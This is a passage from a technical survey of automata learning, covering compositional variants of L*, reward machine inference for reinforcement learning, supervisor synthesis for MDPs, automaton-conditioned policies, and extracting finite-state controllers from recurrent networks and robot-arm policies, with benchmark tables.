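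This explains how three automata can take fewer queries than one smaller automaton. In the cycle from the previous section, input a steps through the outputs x, y and z, and input b reverses the direction. The whole machine has six states, one for each combination of position and direction. The part for x needs only three, one for each number of steps until the next x. It can ignore the direction because it does not distinguish y from z. The three positions in one direction include every distance to x, to y and to z, so three rows can provide the states of all three parts, while L* needs six.

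Koenders and Moerman also tested OL* on machines made of several small random automata. The automata share the inputs a and b but have different outputs, and two further inputs switch between them. One such machine has 10,000 states, while its projections have 95 in total. OL* needed far fewer input symbols than L* on these machines.

On a second set of benchmarks, with 4 to 4,860 states, OL* did no better than L* and sometimes did worse. Those systems also consist of small automata, with 2 to 13 states each, but many of the automata share outputs. The part for a shared output has to follow every automaton that can emit it, so it may be as large as the whole machine. OL* then adds columns to separate the parts, but the extra columns don't help.

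### Finding which inputs belong together

The second set of benchmarks comes from *Compositional Learning for Interleaving Parallel Automata*, by Labbaf, Groote and colleagues, which splits systems by input instead. Its algorithm, CL*, assumes that no two parts share an input and that the output for an input depends only on the part that reads it. CL* does not require the number of parts, or the inputs each one reads, to be specified in advance.

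Suppose the robot beeps whenever an event changes its condition. It beeps on getting wet (w) if it was dry, on drying off (d) if it was wet, on a low-battery report (b) if the battery was fine, and on charging (c) if the battery was low. CL* starts with four learners, one for each input. The learner for d tests only the sequences d, dd and so on. The robot starts dry, so it never beeps in these tests, and the learner builds a model in which d never causes a beep.

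The combined hypotheses predict one beep for the history wd, but the robot beeps twice. This counterexample shows that w and d affect each other, so CL* merges their alphabets and learns a two-state part for both. The history bc leads to the second merge, after which the two parts describe the robot correctly.

CL* relies on short counterexamples, because a long one may contain inputs unrelated to the error. Labbaf and colleagues prove that CL* splits a system into as many independent parts as possible. On combinations of components from an industrial automotive system, it needed significantly fewer resets and input symbols than L*.

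### When parts share events

Parts that share events are harder to learn. As in the previous section, suppose that the wetness part reads w, d and r and allows a recharge (r) only when the robot is dry. The battery part reads b and r and allows r only when the battery is low. Suppose also that a recharge fills the battery, so another b must occur before the next recharge.

At the start, the robot blocks r because the battery part does, but testing the whole robot shows only that at least one part blocks r. A possible history is more informative, because every part must allow the events in it that the part reads. For example, if br is possible, the wetness part allows r and the battery part allows br.

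Henry and colleagues use this difference in a program called CoalA. Suppose the learner for the wetness part has a query for wr. Running wr on the robot would not help, because the battery is not low. But CoalA has already learned that the battery part allows br, so it combines the two words into wbr. If the robot blocks wbr, the wetness part must be the cause.

Sometimes CoalA has not yet observed a suitable word. For example, to query the wetness part about rr, it needs a word that contains two recharges and is allowed by the battery part, such as brbr. Until then, it fills the table entry with a wildcard that can match either answer. Finding the smallest automaton for such a table is NP-hard, as it is for the incomplete logs discussed earlier. CoalA first tries a version of RPNI and uses a solver only if the resulting automaton may not be the smallest.

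A counterexample can also introduce an error into a learner's table. Suppose the current hypotheses allow two recharges after a single b, but the robot blocks brr. Only the battery hypothesis is wrong, but CoalA cannot determine this, so it makes the battery learner forbid brr and the wetness learner mistakenly forbid rr. Before recording rr as forbidden, the wetness learner saves a copy of its table. If the robot later allows brbr, the learner goes back to the saved copy. If it overwrote the entry instead, it could run forever if such mistakes kept occurring. Henry and colleagues prove that each counterexample is correct for at least one part, and that the process terminates if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample.

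CoalA finds the parts' alphabets during learning. It starts with one part per event, and the part learned for r never allows recharging. The teacher then returns br as a counterexample. The robot allows br and blocks r, but a part that reads only r cannot distinguish the two. Since the words differ in b, CoalA creates a part that reads both b and r.

The next counterexample is wbr, which the robot blocks although it allows w and br. A part that reads w together with either b or r could explain this, and CoalA may choose either pair. If it chooses w and r, it can reach the correct alphabets once a further counterexample, wdbr, shows that d matters too. If it chooses w and b, it can leave an unnecessary connection, which makes the parts larger. CoalA has no method for finding the best division overall.

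Henry and colleagues tested CoalA on more than 630 systems, including 300 random combinations of four to nine parts and 328 systems from Petri nets. Petri nets are diagrams of processes that can run at the same time. On systems with many parallel parts, CoalA needed up to five orders of magnitude fewer membership queries than L*. The table shows four realistic models.

| Model | States | Membership queries, CoalA | Membership queries, L* | Equivalence queries, CoalA | Equivalence queries, L* |
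|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers and consumers, small | 170 | 451 | 160,126 | 22 | 30 |
| Producers and consumers, large | 30,344 | 2,454 | 222,567,729 | 34 | 193 |
| Cloud management, small | 690 | 7,686 | 2,740,128 | 106 | 88 |
| Cloud management, large | 10,824 | 33,616 | 91,178,900 | 111 | 227 |

An earlier version that was given the alphabets in advance needed 1,269 membership queries and 17 equivalence queries for the large producer-consumer model, so discovering the alphabets roughly doubled the number of queries. Part of the reduction relative to L* is probably due to L*'s own inefficiency, since TTT or L# would also have needed fewer queries to learn the whole system.

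CoalA does more computing between queries than L*, and it took 709 seconds on the large cloud model, compared with 143 for L*. But the teacher in this experiment was a fast program with access to the model. If each membership query took a millisecond, the queries alone would take 34 seconds for CoalA and 25 hours for L*.

### Parts that the learner can query directly

An engineer who builds a new system from purchased parts can still test each part alone. Fujinami, Waga and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration*. The learner must know how the parts are connected, but it never has to infer a part's answer from the behaviour of the whole system. However, a purchased part often has functions that the new system never uses, and learning them wastes queries.

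Their algorithm uses the current hypotheses to work out which combinations of states the system can reach, and therefore which inputs each part can receive in each state. It queries only those inputs. In one example, a part switches on and never switches off, so the learner can ignore everything the neighbouring part would do after an "off" signal.

The learner asks equivalence queries about the whole system, because a query about one part could return a counterexample that involves a function the system never uses. When the system's output differs from that of the hypotheses, the learner follows the signals between the parts until it finds a part whose hypothesis gives the wrong output. The inputs that this part received become its counterexample.

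Fujinami and colleagues tested this on ten random systems, each with a central part and three others, in which about half of every part was redundant. These are the averages:

| Method | States learned | Queries, excluding tests | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system as one automaton | 3,200 | 238,000 | 1 of 10 |
| Every part in full | 540 | 37,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the reachable behaviour of each part | 37 | 2,300 | 10 of 10 |

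Random tests replaced the equivalence queries, but they usually missed an error for the whole system. An embedded system may take one second to reset and 10 milliseconds to process each input. At that speed, learning the full parts would take about 11 hours of queries, and learning their reachable behaviour would take about 40 minutes.

The analysis becomes slow when parts have many connections, because a part's alphabet grows exponentially with its number of incoming signals. With seven parts around the central one and no deliberate redundancy, the most precise version exceeded the one-hour limit on nine of ten systems. A coarser version finished all ten and reduced the queries from 280,000 to 179,000, but computing time rose from 5 seconds to 646. In the largest systems the method has learned, the parts have only dozens of states.

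### Parts with clocks

Some rules depend on time. For example, the robot might have to wait more than five minutes after drying off before it recharges. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach behind CoalA to such rules. The learner must know the number of parts and which events each one reads. Each part has one clock, which restarts at every event the part reads. A low-battery report does not restart the wetness part's clock, so the learner adds together the delays before and after the report.

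No learner can try every possible delay, but the rules compare clocks only with whole numbers. A part therefore treats delays of 5.2 and 5.9 minutes the same way, and one test covers every delay between five and six minutes. As in CoalA, the learner uses wildcards and returns to saved tables. If the learner terminates, the result is correct, but Chen and colleagues cannot guarantee that it always terminates.

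The new method learned 213 of 240 random systems within five minutes each. Two methods that learn a single automaton learned 175 and 89. Nearly all of the lead over the better of these came from the 60 largest systems, of which the new method learned 46 and the other two learned 12 and 3. Of the remaining 180, the new method learned 167 and the better of the other two learned 163. The new method returned to a saved table in 112 of its 213 successful runs, at most 11 times in a run.

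It also learned all six systems adapted from published case studies, whereas the better single-automaton method learned two. On one of those two, Fischer's protocol, which keeps processes from using a shared resource at the same time, it took 470 seconds, while the single-automaton method took 4.5 seconds.

A learned part may not describe the real part on its own, even when the learned parts together behave exactly like the whole robot. Suppose two parts both read only r, and one of them requires a wait of more than five minutes before every recharge. Tests of the whole robot cannot then show whether the other requires a wait of three minutes, because both clocks restart at the same moments and the first part already blocks every earlier recharge.

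### When splitting fails

The methods require different knowledge, and each has cases in which it saves little.

| Method | What the learner must know about the parts | When it saves little |
|---|---|---|
| Moerman | How to divide the output | The outputs depend on the same memory |
| OL* | Nothing | Parts share outputs, or one action depends on everything |
| CL* | That no two parts share an input | Inputs affect each other's outputs |
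| CoalA | Nothing, but they must combine through shared events | The parts run one after another |
| Fujinami and colleagues | How they are connected, with access to each | Parts have many connections |
| Chen and colleagues | Their number and the events each reads | The whole system is small |

Neither OL* nor CL* helps with the robot that explores, charges or dries off. Its policy has four states, and the OL* parts for charging and drying off each need all four. CL* splits by input, but the action after a low-battery report depends on whether the robot is wet, so CL* has to merge b with w. For similar reasons it then adds d and c, which leaves a single part with the whole alphabet.

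Splitting also saves little when the parts take turns. If a 100-state phase follows another 100-state phase, the whole system has about 200 states, as many as the two parts combined. The Petri nets in the CoalA experiments were mostly of this kind. Henry and colleagues report that CoalA found between two and nine parts in them but needed more equivalence queries than L*.

The final check can still take many tests after a successful split. In most of these methods the learner can test only the whole system, and a systematic test suite such as the W-method's has to cover every state of the combined hypothesis. For the large producer-consumer model this means at least 30,344 tests, about 12 times the 2,454 membership queries that CoalA needed to learn the parts. CoalA did not need these tests in the experiments because its teacher knew the model and always returned a shortest counterexample.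 A learner with direct access to the parts can test each one alone, but then it also has to test the functions that the system never uses.

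## From a task automaton to actions

The DFA for the grid task classifies runs but doesn't choose moves. To choose them, a program also needs a model of the environment or has to learn by trial and error what each move does.

### The product of the environment and the DFA

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment in which the outcome of an action depends only on the current state and the action. It has four parts:

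- S is the finite set of states, here the 64 cells of the grid.
- A is the set of actions, here moves in four directions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- s₀ is the initial state.

A labelling function L connects the MDP to the DFA by giving the event that happens when the robot enters a cell, such as w for a water tile. Blank tiles get the empty word, which leaves the DFA where it is. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, in *Hybrid Offline Passive Grammatical Inference and Online Planning for Non-Markovian Tasks*, define the product of the two as an MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of a cell and a DFA state, with the transition probabilities

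P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot's next cell is random, but once it is known, the DFA's next state is determined by its current state and that cell. With 64 cells and five DFA states, the product has 320 states. If a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds or fails, the robot only needs to remember whether it is dry or wet, besides its current cell. The product then has 64 · 2 + 2 = 130 states, including one for success and one for failure.

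If the program knows the probabilities, it can calculate the best chance of success V from each pair. V is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and for every other pair

V(s, q) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))),

where the sum runs over all cells s′. The program starts with 0 for all unfinished pairs and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. For example, the wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 per step, so a route with three cells directly above lava succeeds at most (31/32)³ = 91% of the time, and a longer route without such cells is better. A push into water is less serious. It leads to a pair with the DFA state wet, from which the best policy goes to a drying tile. The handwritten policy in the first section simply carried on after such a push.

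A policy π on the product gives an action for every pair, and this makes it a transducer policy. The transducer's input is the current cell s, its memory is the DFA state q, and at each step it computes

- next state: q′ = δ(q, L(s))
- output: π(s, q′).

The move can depend on whether the robot is wet, as in the two-state policy from the first section. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes the same policy from the viewpoint of an observer who cannot see q. To that observer, the robot's action seems to depend on the whole history of cells, but two histories that lead to the same DFA state and the same cell always give the same choice. If π chooses its actions at random, the transducer outputs action probabilities instead of single actions.

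### Learning a reward machine by acting

Often the agent has no task automaton and only receives rewards. A reward machine is a transducer that reads events and emits rewards. For the grid task, it can have three states (dry, wet and finished) and emit 1 when a dry robot recharges for the first time and 0 otherwise. An agent that considers only its current cell cannot predict the reward, because the same charger sometimes gives 1 and sometimes 0.

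Xu, Wu and colleagues use L* to learn the reward machine while the agent learns to act (*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2020). Each symbol is an event together with its reward, and L* learns the DFA that accepts exactly the correct records, which has one more state than the reward machine. One possible membership query is whether (w, 0)(d, 0)(r, 1) is correct, meaning that the robot gets a reward of 0 for getting wet, 0 for drying off and 1 for recharging.

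To answer, the agent has to make these events happen. The program gives it a temporary reward of 1 each time the next event in the query occurs, and the agent uses Q-learning to learn to produce the sequence. The answer is yes if the real rewards match the query and no if they differ. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the program records a provisional no and corrects it if the sequence occurs later. It also keeps earlier records, so it can answer many queries without new episodes.

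For an equivalence query, the agent pursues the real reward with the hypothesis as its memory. It updates its score for each action by

score(s, q, a) ← (1 − α) · score(s, q, a) + α · (reward + γ · maxₐ′ score(s′, q′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate and γ < 1 reduces the value of later rewards. One real step can update the scores for every memory state. When a dry robot enters a charger, for example, the hypothesis also predicts what the same move would have earned if the robot had been wet.

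A counterexample is a record in which a reward differs from the one the hypothesis predicts. A low total reward is not enough, because an agent that has not found the charger receives no reward even if the hypothesis is right. An error can remain in the hypothesis if the agent never produces the events that would expose it.

Xu and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if every episode has at least 2^(|S|+1) · (n + 1) − 1 steps, where n is the number of states in the reward machine. For a grid of 64 cells (|S| = 64) and a reward machine with three states (n = 3), this is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ steps. Their experiments used episodes of 200 to 800 steps on larger grids, so the theorem does not cover them.

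They compared the method with three others of the time: one that inferred reward machines passively with a SAT solver, another reward-machine learner, and a neural network that received a history of states. The tasks were to visit places or collect materials in a given order. On four of the five tasks, only the L* method found an optimal policy within the training time, taking 170,000 to 1.8 million steps on average. On the fifth, it took about 4.0 million steps and the SAT-based method took 4.5 million. That is 11% fewer steps, although the paper's introduction describes the smallest advantage as "88.8% faster", which is close to the ratio of the two step counts.

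Alinejad and colleagues later used RPNI to learn the task automaton from recorded successes and failures, and then used Q-learning on the product. In two grid worlds, their agent improved faster than three methods that learn the automaton during training, including that of Xu and colleagues. But their method needs a log that contains successful runs, and an agent without a task automaton may rarely succeed by chance.

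Comparing rewards exactly also fails if the rewards are noisy. If the reward for a successful recharge varies slightly each time, almost every episode looks like a counterexample. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, handle this with machines that emit random rewards. They use a constraint solver instead of L* to find the smallest such machine, and prove that their method converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

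### Hidden states and unseen rewards

A reward machine may have too little memory when the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sees only which of four areas it is in. It has to fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the toilet before it sits down, so the smallest reward machine has two states. But the agent also has to remember whether it has the key, because the door stays closed without it.

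They therefore learn a separate transition machine, which predicts the next observation. The policy uses the current observation and the states of both machines. Their algorithm, a form of RPNI, learns the transition machine first and adds that machine's state to every observation in the log. The reward machine then doesn't have to account for differences caused by the door.

On a 4 by 4 grid, the algorithm took 3.9 seconds, while two earlier methods for learning from logs took about 5,500 and more than 6,000 seconds. From 1,000 traces on a 25 by 25 grid, it learned a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. When the researchers left the transition machine's state out of the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 states. A Q-learning agent that used the two small machines as memory learned an optimal policy on this grid. The method works only in deterministic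 environments, so it could not handle the wind in the robot's grid.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) recovers the reward machine from an expert's policy when the learner sees no rewards. This resembles learning from demonstrations, except that the learner is assumed to know the expert's action probabilities. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. A SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that sends the two histories in every such pair to different states. This is the Myhill-Nerode argument with the expert's actions in place of yes-or-no answers.

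The 2025 method requires the labelling function, which specifies the event each cell produces. The 2026 successor by Shehab and colleagues learns this function too. They prove that histories of up to |S| · u² cells contain enough information, where |S| is the number of cells in the environment and u is an upper limit on the number of states in the machine. For 64 cells and u = 3, this is 576 cells. The number of such histories is enormous, so an active version requests longer ones only when necessary. The learned machine may still differ from the real one in ways that do not affect the expert's behaviour in that environment.

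### Supervisors that forbid actions

Unlike a policy, a supervisor forbids some actions and lets the robot choose among the rest, which is useful if the robot has other goals or circumstances change. *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Lin, 2017) uses L* to learn a supervisor as a DFA that reads state-action pairs. The supervisor must keep the probability of a bad event within k steps at or below p, whichever allowed actions the robot chooses.

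The teacher is mainly a model checker, a program that calculates whether a model meets a requirement. It first finds the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds p, no supervisor can help. Otherwise the loop starts with a supervisor that allows everything:

1. The model checker calculates the highest risk of any policy that the supervisor allows.
2. If the risk exceeds p, the program takes the riskiest policy and finds its most probable path to the bad event, leaving out paths that the safest policy would take. L* receives this path as a counterexample to forbid.
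3. If the risk is within the limit, the program looks for a path that the supervisor blocks although no counterexample requires it. L* receives this path as a counterexample to allow.
4. L* updates its table and proposes a new supervisor. The loop ends when neither kind of counterexample exists.

The program answers yes to a membership query for any path that is possible in the MDP until a counterexample rules it out. An answer can therefore change from yes to no during the run, which never happens in ordinary L*. When it does, the learner has to check again that its table is closed and consistent.

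In a small grid example, the chance of reaching a certain cell within five steps could be at most 60%. The loop ended after four rounds with a five-state supervisor that kept the risk to at most 57.3%. With a limit of 50%, the loop took 14 rounds and produced an 18-state supervisor that kept the risk to at most 49.8%.

Wu and colleagues prove that if a suitable supervisor exists for a single agent, the loop ends with one that meets the requirement. They also prove that this supervisor always leaves at least one action available, but only if all actions in a state can lead to the same set of next states. The robot's grid does not satisfy this condition, because moving left and moving right lead to different cells. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with k. Their upper limit is (|S| · |A|)ᵏ, which is about 1.1 trillion for 64 cells, four moves and five steps.

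The method aims to allow as much as possible, but it does not guarantee the most permissive supervisor, and a single most permissive supervisor may not exist. Suppose the robot takes one of two corridors by chance, and allowing the shortcut in either corridor adds 8 percentage points to its overall risk. If the limit is 10%, a supervisor can allow either shortcut but not both, so each of the two possible supervisors allows a shortcut that the other forbids.

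When there are several agents, L* learns one supervisor for each. When the model checker finds a counterexample, the program changes the supervisor of the agent that initiated the last action. The model checker replaces some agents with smaller approximations to avoid building the product of all of them. The combined system still meets the requirement, but a supervisor may leave its agent with no allowed action.

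### Policies that take an automaton as input

Each of these controllers is built for one task, so a new DFA requires new planning or training. A neural network policy can instead take the DFA as an input along with its observations. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained such policies on many tasks so that they could follow new ones without retraining.

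A separate network, the encoder, turns the DFA into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. It treats the DFA as a graph with a node for every state and every transition. In each round, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, and information travels backwards from the accepting state to the initial one. If the task consists of several DFAs that must all accept, an extra "and" node collects the results from their initial states. The encoder can therefore take the three rules of the grid task as separate DFAs instead of their product. After each event, a program moves every DFA to its next state, removes the parts the agent no longer needs, and re-encodes the remaining task.

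Learning to read DFAs and move around at the same time proved too hard, so the researchers first trained the encoder in an artificial environment where the agent chooses events directly. They built the training DFAs from chains of small tasks, each requiring one event and forbidding others, and changed some transitions at random. They then froze the encoder and trained the policy in the real environment.

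On a 7 by 7 grid with letters on some cells, the policy completed more than 95% of random tasks of the kind it had trained on. It barely learned when the encoder had not been trained beforehand. Another policy trained only on combinations of one-step tasks, yet completed 90% of tasks from the full range because the encoder had been trained on longer ones. The policy also avoids a weakness of planners that pursue one subgoal at a time. If the task is to visit an orange cell and then a green one, such a planner goes to the nearest orange cell even if another orange cell is much closer to a green one.

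These results did not rule out that the encoder gives two different tasks the same embedding, in which case no policy could treat them differently. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder to reproduce a distance between DFAs:

d(A, B) = maxₐ ( |R(A, a) − R(B, a)| + γ · d(Aₐ, Bₐ) ).

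Here a is an event, Aₐ is the task that remains of A after a, and R is 1 if the event completes the task, −1 if it makes the task impossible and 0 otherwise. The distance is zero exactly when no continuation distinguishes the two tasks. If training reaches the optimum and the encoder is large enough, two DFAs get the same embedding only if they represent the same task, and a policy that receives embeddings can be as good as one that receives the DFAs.

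The usual training methods do not guarantee the optimum. In tests, though, the encoder gave a different embedding to every distinct task sampled, including DFAs with 11 to 20 states, although it had trained only on DFAs with at most ten. The threshold for counting embeddings as different was only 10⁻⁸, and a policy may not be able to use such a small difference. The paper also proves that the number of clearly suboptimal steps during learning is polynomial in |S| times the number of possible DFAs. But the number of possible DFAs is huge. With three unfinished states, two final ones and four events, there are 5¹² (about 244 million) transition tables, though many describe the same task.

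*Tensorized Automata* (Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri, November 2026) represents task progress as a row of 16 bits, called slots, so the remaining task does not have to be encoded again after every event. The method is based on alternating automata, in which an event can lead to several states joined by "and" or "or". Each slot stands for a set of obligations, and the agent completes the task by meeting all those in any one active slot. For the task of observing a and b in either order, the first slot contains both obligations. If b occurs, a slot containing only a becomes active. When a then occurs, a slot with no obligations becomes active, which shows that the task is complete. Each event updates the row by multiplying it by a fixed matrix of zeros and ones.

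Because several slots can be active at once, 16 slots can represent tasks whose smallest DFA has many more than 16 states. The row provably tracks the remaining task exactly if all the reachable sets of obligations fit into the slots. In a test, the combined machine was exactly right for all 30 pairs of tasks joined by "and" that were certain to fit, but for only six of the 30 pairs that might not fit.

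The policy receives the average of the learned embeddings of the active slots. The table shows its success on new tasks in XLand and in the grid of letters. In XLand, the agent sees only a 5 by 5 part of a 9 by 9 room. In the grid of letters, the policy received a new embedding of the remaining task after each event instead of the average. RAD is the earlier encoder by Yalcinkaya and colleagues.

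| Test tasks | No task information | New encoder | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand, tasks small enough for RAD | 51.0% | 65.3% | 70.9% |
| XLand, tasks with at least two events | 62.3% | 77.3% | not tested |
| XLand, tasks without combinations | 74.9% | 83.3% | not tested |
| Grid of letters | 30.8% | 70.2% | 87.2% |

An agent in XLand often succeeds without knowing its task, so the new encoder adds only 8 to 15 percentage points there. With this encoder, the agent's success rate was 99.4% on tasks whose smallest DFAs have 33 to 128 states, but there were only four such tasks, and a large DFA can describe an easy task if it allows many ways to succeed. RAD is still clearly better in the grid of letters, but its lead in XLand is too small to be conclusive. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that success was low on some tasks with long paths, although an agent that saw the whole room could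 have finished them in time. Their agent had an exact memory of its task, but this did not make up for seeing little of the room and not remembering where it had been.

### What a person can read

For the 64-cell grid, a person can read the entire controller, which is a small DFA and a table of 128 moves. With a neural policy, only the task memory stays readable. A display can show that the DFA is in the state wet and that the robot must dry off before it recharges, and a program can prove that the DFA rejects every history in which the robot recharges while wet. Neither shows that the network will send the robot to the drying tile. A person can still correct a rule by editing one transition, but because the network receives an embedding instead of the DFA, only tests can show how the edit changes the robot's behaviour.

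The task memory is also only as reliable as the labelling function. If the sensor misses w, the DFA stays in the state dry, and even a perfect policy on the product sends the wet robot to the charger. Researchers have extracted finite-state controllers from trained networks to make the low-level policy readable as well, as the next section describes.

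## Finite-state controllers for robots and neural networks

A transducer policy uses discrete symbols and states, but a robot's camera produces images and a trained network stores its memory as a vector of numbers. To recover such a policy, a learner has to decide which images count as the same observation and which memory vectors count as the same state. L* identifies states by comparing responses, and its first use on neural networks kept this approach. Later methods group similar vectors instead, which lets them work from recordings but loses most of the guarantees of L*.

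### A recurrent network as the teacher

A recurrent neural network reads a word one symbol at a time, computing a new vector from the previous vector and the current symbol. A classifier then accepts or rejects the word based on the last vector. Membership queries are easy because the learner can run any word through the network. Equivalence queries are harder because the network has no list of states to compare with the hypothesis. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) answers equivalence queries with a second, rougher automaton built from the network's vectors.

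The program divides the space of vectors into regions and treats each region as a state, starting with a single region for everything. It then explores the regions from the network's initial vector and runs the L* hypothesis on the same words. It looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the hypothesis classify a word differently. This word is a counterexample.
- Two words lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some continuation separates those two states, because L* always proposes a minimal DFA. The program adds this continuation to both words and runs them through the network. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either word, the program returns that word as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the program splits it.

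Suppose a network has learned the wet-robot rule and the hypothesis already separates dry from wet. The vectors for ε and w start in the same region, but r separates their states in the hypothesis. The network accepts r and rejects wr, as the hypothesis predicts, so the program draws a boundary between the two vectors.

In the terms of the Lean proof described earlier, this teacher is sound but not complete. Every counterexample is genuine, so every state of the extracted DFA reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. But if the two automata agree, both may still be wrong. Weiss and colleagues ran 54 extractions from networks trained on small random languages, allowing 30 seconds for each. In 36, the program extracted exactly the language the network had trained on. In one, it stopped at a two-state DFA that fitted the network badly.

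An older method by Omlin and Giles first cuts every dimension of the vector space into equal intervals. With only two intervals per dimension, a 50-dimensional space has 2⁵⁰ regions. On the same networks, the method often produced DFAs with more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

The most useful results came from networks that seemed perfect. One correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words as balanced or unbalanced parentheses. Each hypothesis handled one more level of nesting than the last, up to eight, though no DFA can recognise this language to unlimited depth. When random samples replaced the regions, L* reached only two levels in the same 400 seconds. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced word that the network accepted. Another network made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples of simple email addresses, yet it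 accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign.

L* reproduces such mistakes as faithfully as the intended rule, so the DFA for a badly trained network keeps growing. For the email network, the DFA had 134 states after 178 seconds, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. The method is therefore better for showing that a network is faulty than for summarising what a faulty network does.

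### From camera images to a transducer

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, adapt L* to robot arms. Their method, ENAP, starts from demonstrations that contain camera images, the arm's position and its movements. Nobody marks where one phase of the task ends and the next begins. ENAP has four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each image and arm position into a feature vector. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups these vectors and chooses the number of groups itself. Each cluster becomes an input symbol.
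2. A recurrent network reads the symbols and movements so far and summarises them in a history vector of 64 numbers. It learns to predict the next movement and the next symbol. Its training also pulls successive history vectors together while the symbol stays the same, and pushes them apart when the symbol changes.
3. A variant of L* groups the history vectors into states and builds a probabilistic transducer. Each transition stores its probability and the average movement in the demonstrations.
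4. Another network learns to correct this average movement for the situation at hand.

If q is the current state, c the current symbol and f the feature vector, the arm's movement is

movement = average(q, c) + correction(q, f, average(q, c)).

For example, the average may move the arm towards a brick, and the correction then aims at the brick's exact position. Training cannot use the movement error to improve the clusters directly, because assigning an image to a cluster is a discrete step with no gradient. Training therefore alternates between adjusting the encoder and the correction with the transducer fixed, and clustering the new feature vectors and learning the transducer again.

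Pan and colleagues illustrate the third step on a grid of 16 numbered cells, where each cell is already a symbol. One demonstration visits cells 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14 and 15, and the other visits 10 instead of 13. The first hypothesis reproduces only the start of these runs. Each counterexample is an initial part of a demonstration that the hypothesis does not reproduce. After three counterexamples, the transducer branches at cell 9 and has a common state after the two paths meet at cell 14.

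### Similarity instead of matching rows

L* compares rows of answers, while ENAP compares history vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The user sets a threshold τ, and the learner keeps a set U of representative vectors, one for each state.

A membership query for a representative u searches the demonstrations for all moments whose history vector has a similarity of at least τ to u. It returns the movement and the next history vector at each of these moments. The table is closed if every next vector h satisfies

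max over u in U of cos(h, u) ≥ τ.

If some h does not, it becomes a new representative, and the transducer gains a state.

Consistency would require that similar histories followed by the same symbol lead to the same state. ENAP never checks this, and Pan and colleagues write that it holds by default. But their transducer can have several successors for one state and symbol. L* would add a column to separate the histories, whereas ENAP records how often each successor occurred. At run time, ENAP picks a successor that can accept the next observed symbol and uses the recorded frequencies to break ties.

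For an equivalence query, the learner follows recorded test runs through the transducer. A run passes if at least one path has the right symbols and average movements close to the recorded ones. If no path fits, the learner adds to U the history vectors up to the point of failure.

With these changes, the correctness proof no longer holds. Histories with different rows must have different states, but histories with different vectors may not need them, since the recurrent network may separate histories that always have the same future. It may also give similar vectors to histories whose futures differ. The resulting transducer may therefore be incorrect or larger than necessary. As with any log, the queries also return only what the demonstrators happened to do. Adding alternative paths to the transducer makes the equivalence check easier to pass but can make the transducer's predictions worse.

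Grouping histories by similarity also depends on the order in which the learner compares them. Suppose τ is 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and three history vectors point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. If the learner starts with the vector at 20 degrees, all three belong to one state. If it starts with the one at 0 degrees, the vector at 40 degrees is too far away and becomes a second state. Requiring rows to be equal avoids this problem, because two rows that both equal a third also equal each other.

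According to Pan and colleagues, a threshold would identify the network's states reliably if training had pushed every number in the history vector close to one of two extreme values. Two patterns of 64 such numbers that differ in a single place have a similarity of 62/64, or about 0.969, so τ must be above this to tell them apart even in the ideal case. They use this condition to motivate the choice of a recurrent network, and judge the automaton by how well the robot performs. An intermediate threshold worked best in their tests.

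### Results on robot arms

The researchers recorded about 400 runs for each simulated task and 25 for each real one. They compared ENAP mainly with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into movements. The table shows how often each policy completed the whole task.

| Task | Comparison model | Parameters, model | Success, model | Parameters, ENAP | Success, ENAP |
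|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes (simulated) | π0 | 3,289 million | 73.4% | 23 million | 76.0% |
| Insert a peg (simulated) | π0 | 3,289 million | 51.6% | 23 million | 63.2% |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | FLOWER | 947 million | 90.6% | 571 million | 96.8% |
| Five steps that build on each other (simulated) | FLOWER | 947 million | 15.9% | 571 million | 28.2% |
| Join Lego bricks (real) | π0.5 | 3,403 million | 58.8% | 23 million | 88.2% |
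| Sort cans by colour (real) | π0.5 | 3,403 million | 76.5% | 23 million | 94.1% |
| Move a clothes hanger (real) | π0.5 | 3,403 million | 64.7% | 23 million | 94.1% |

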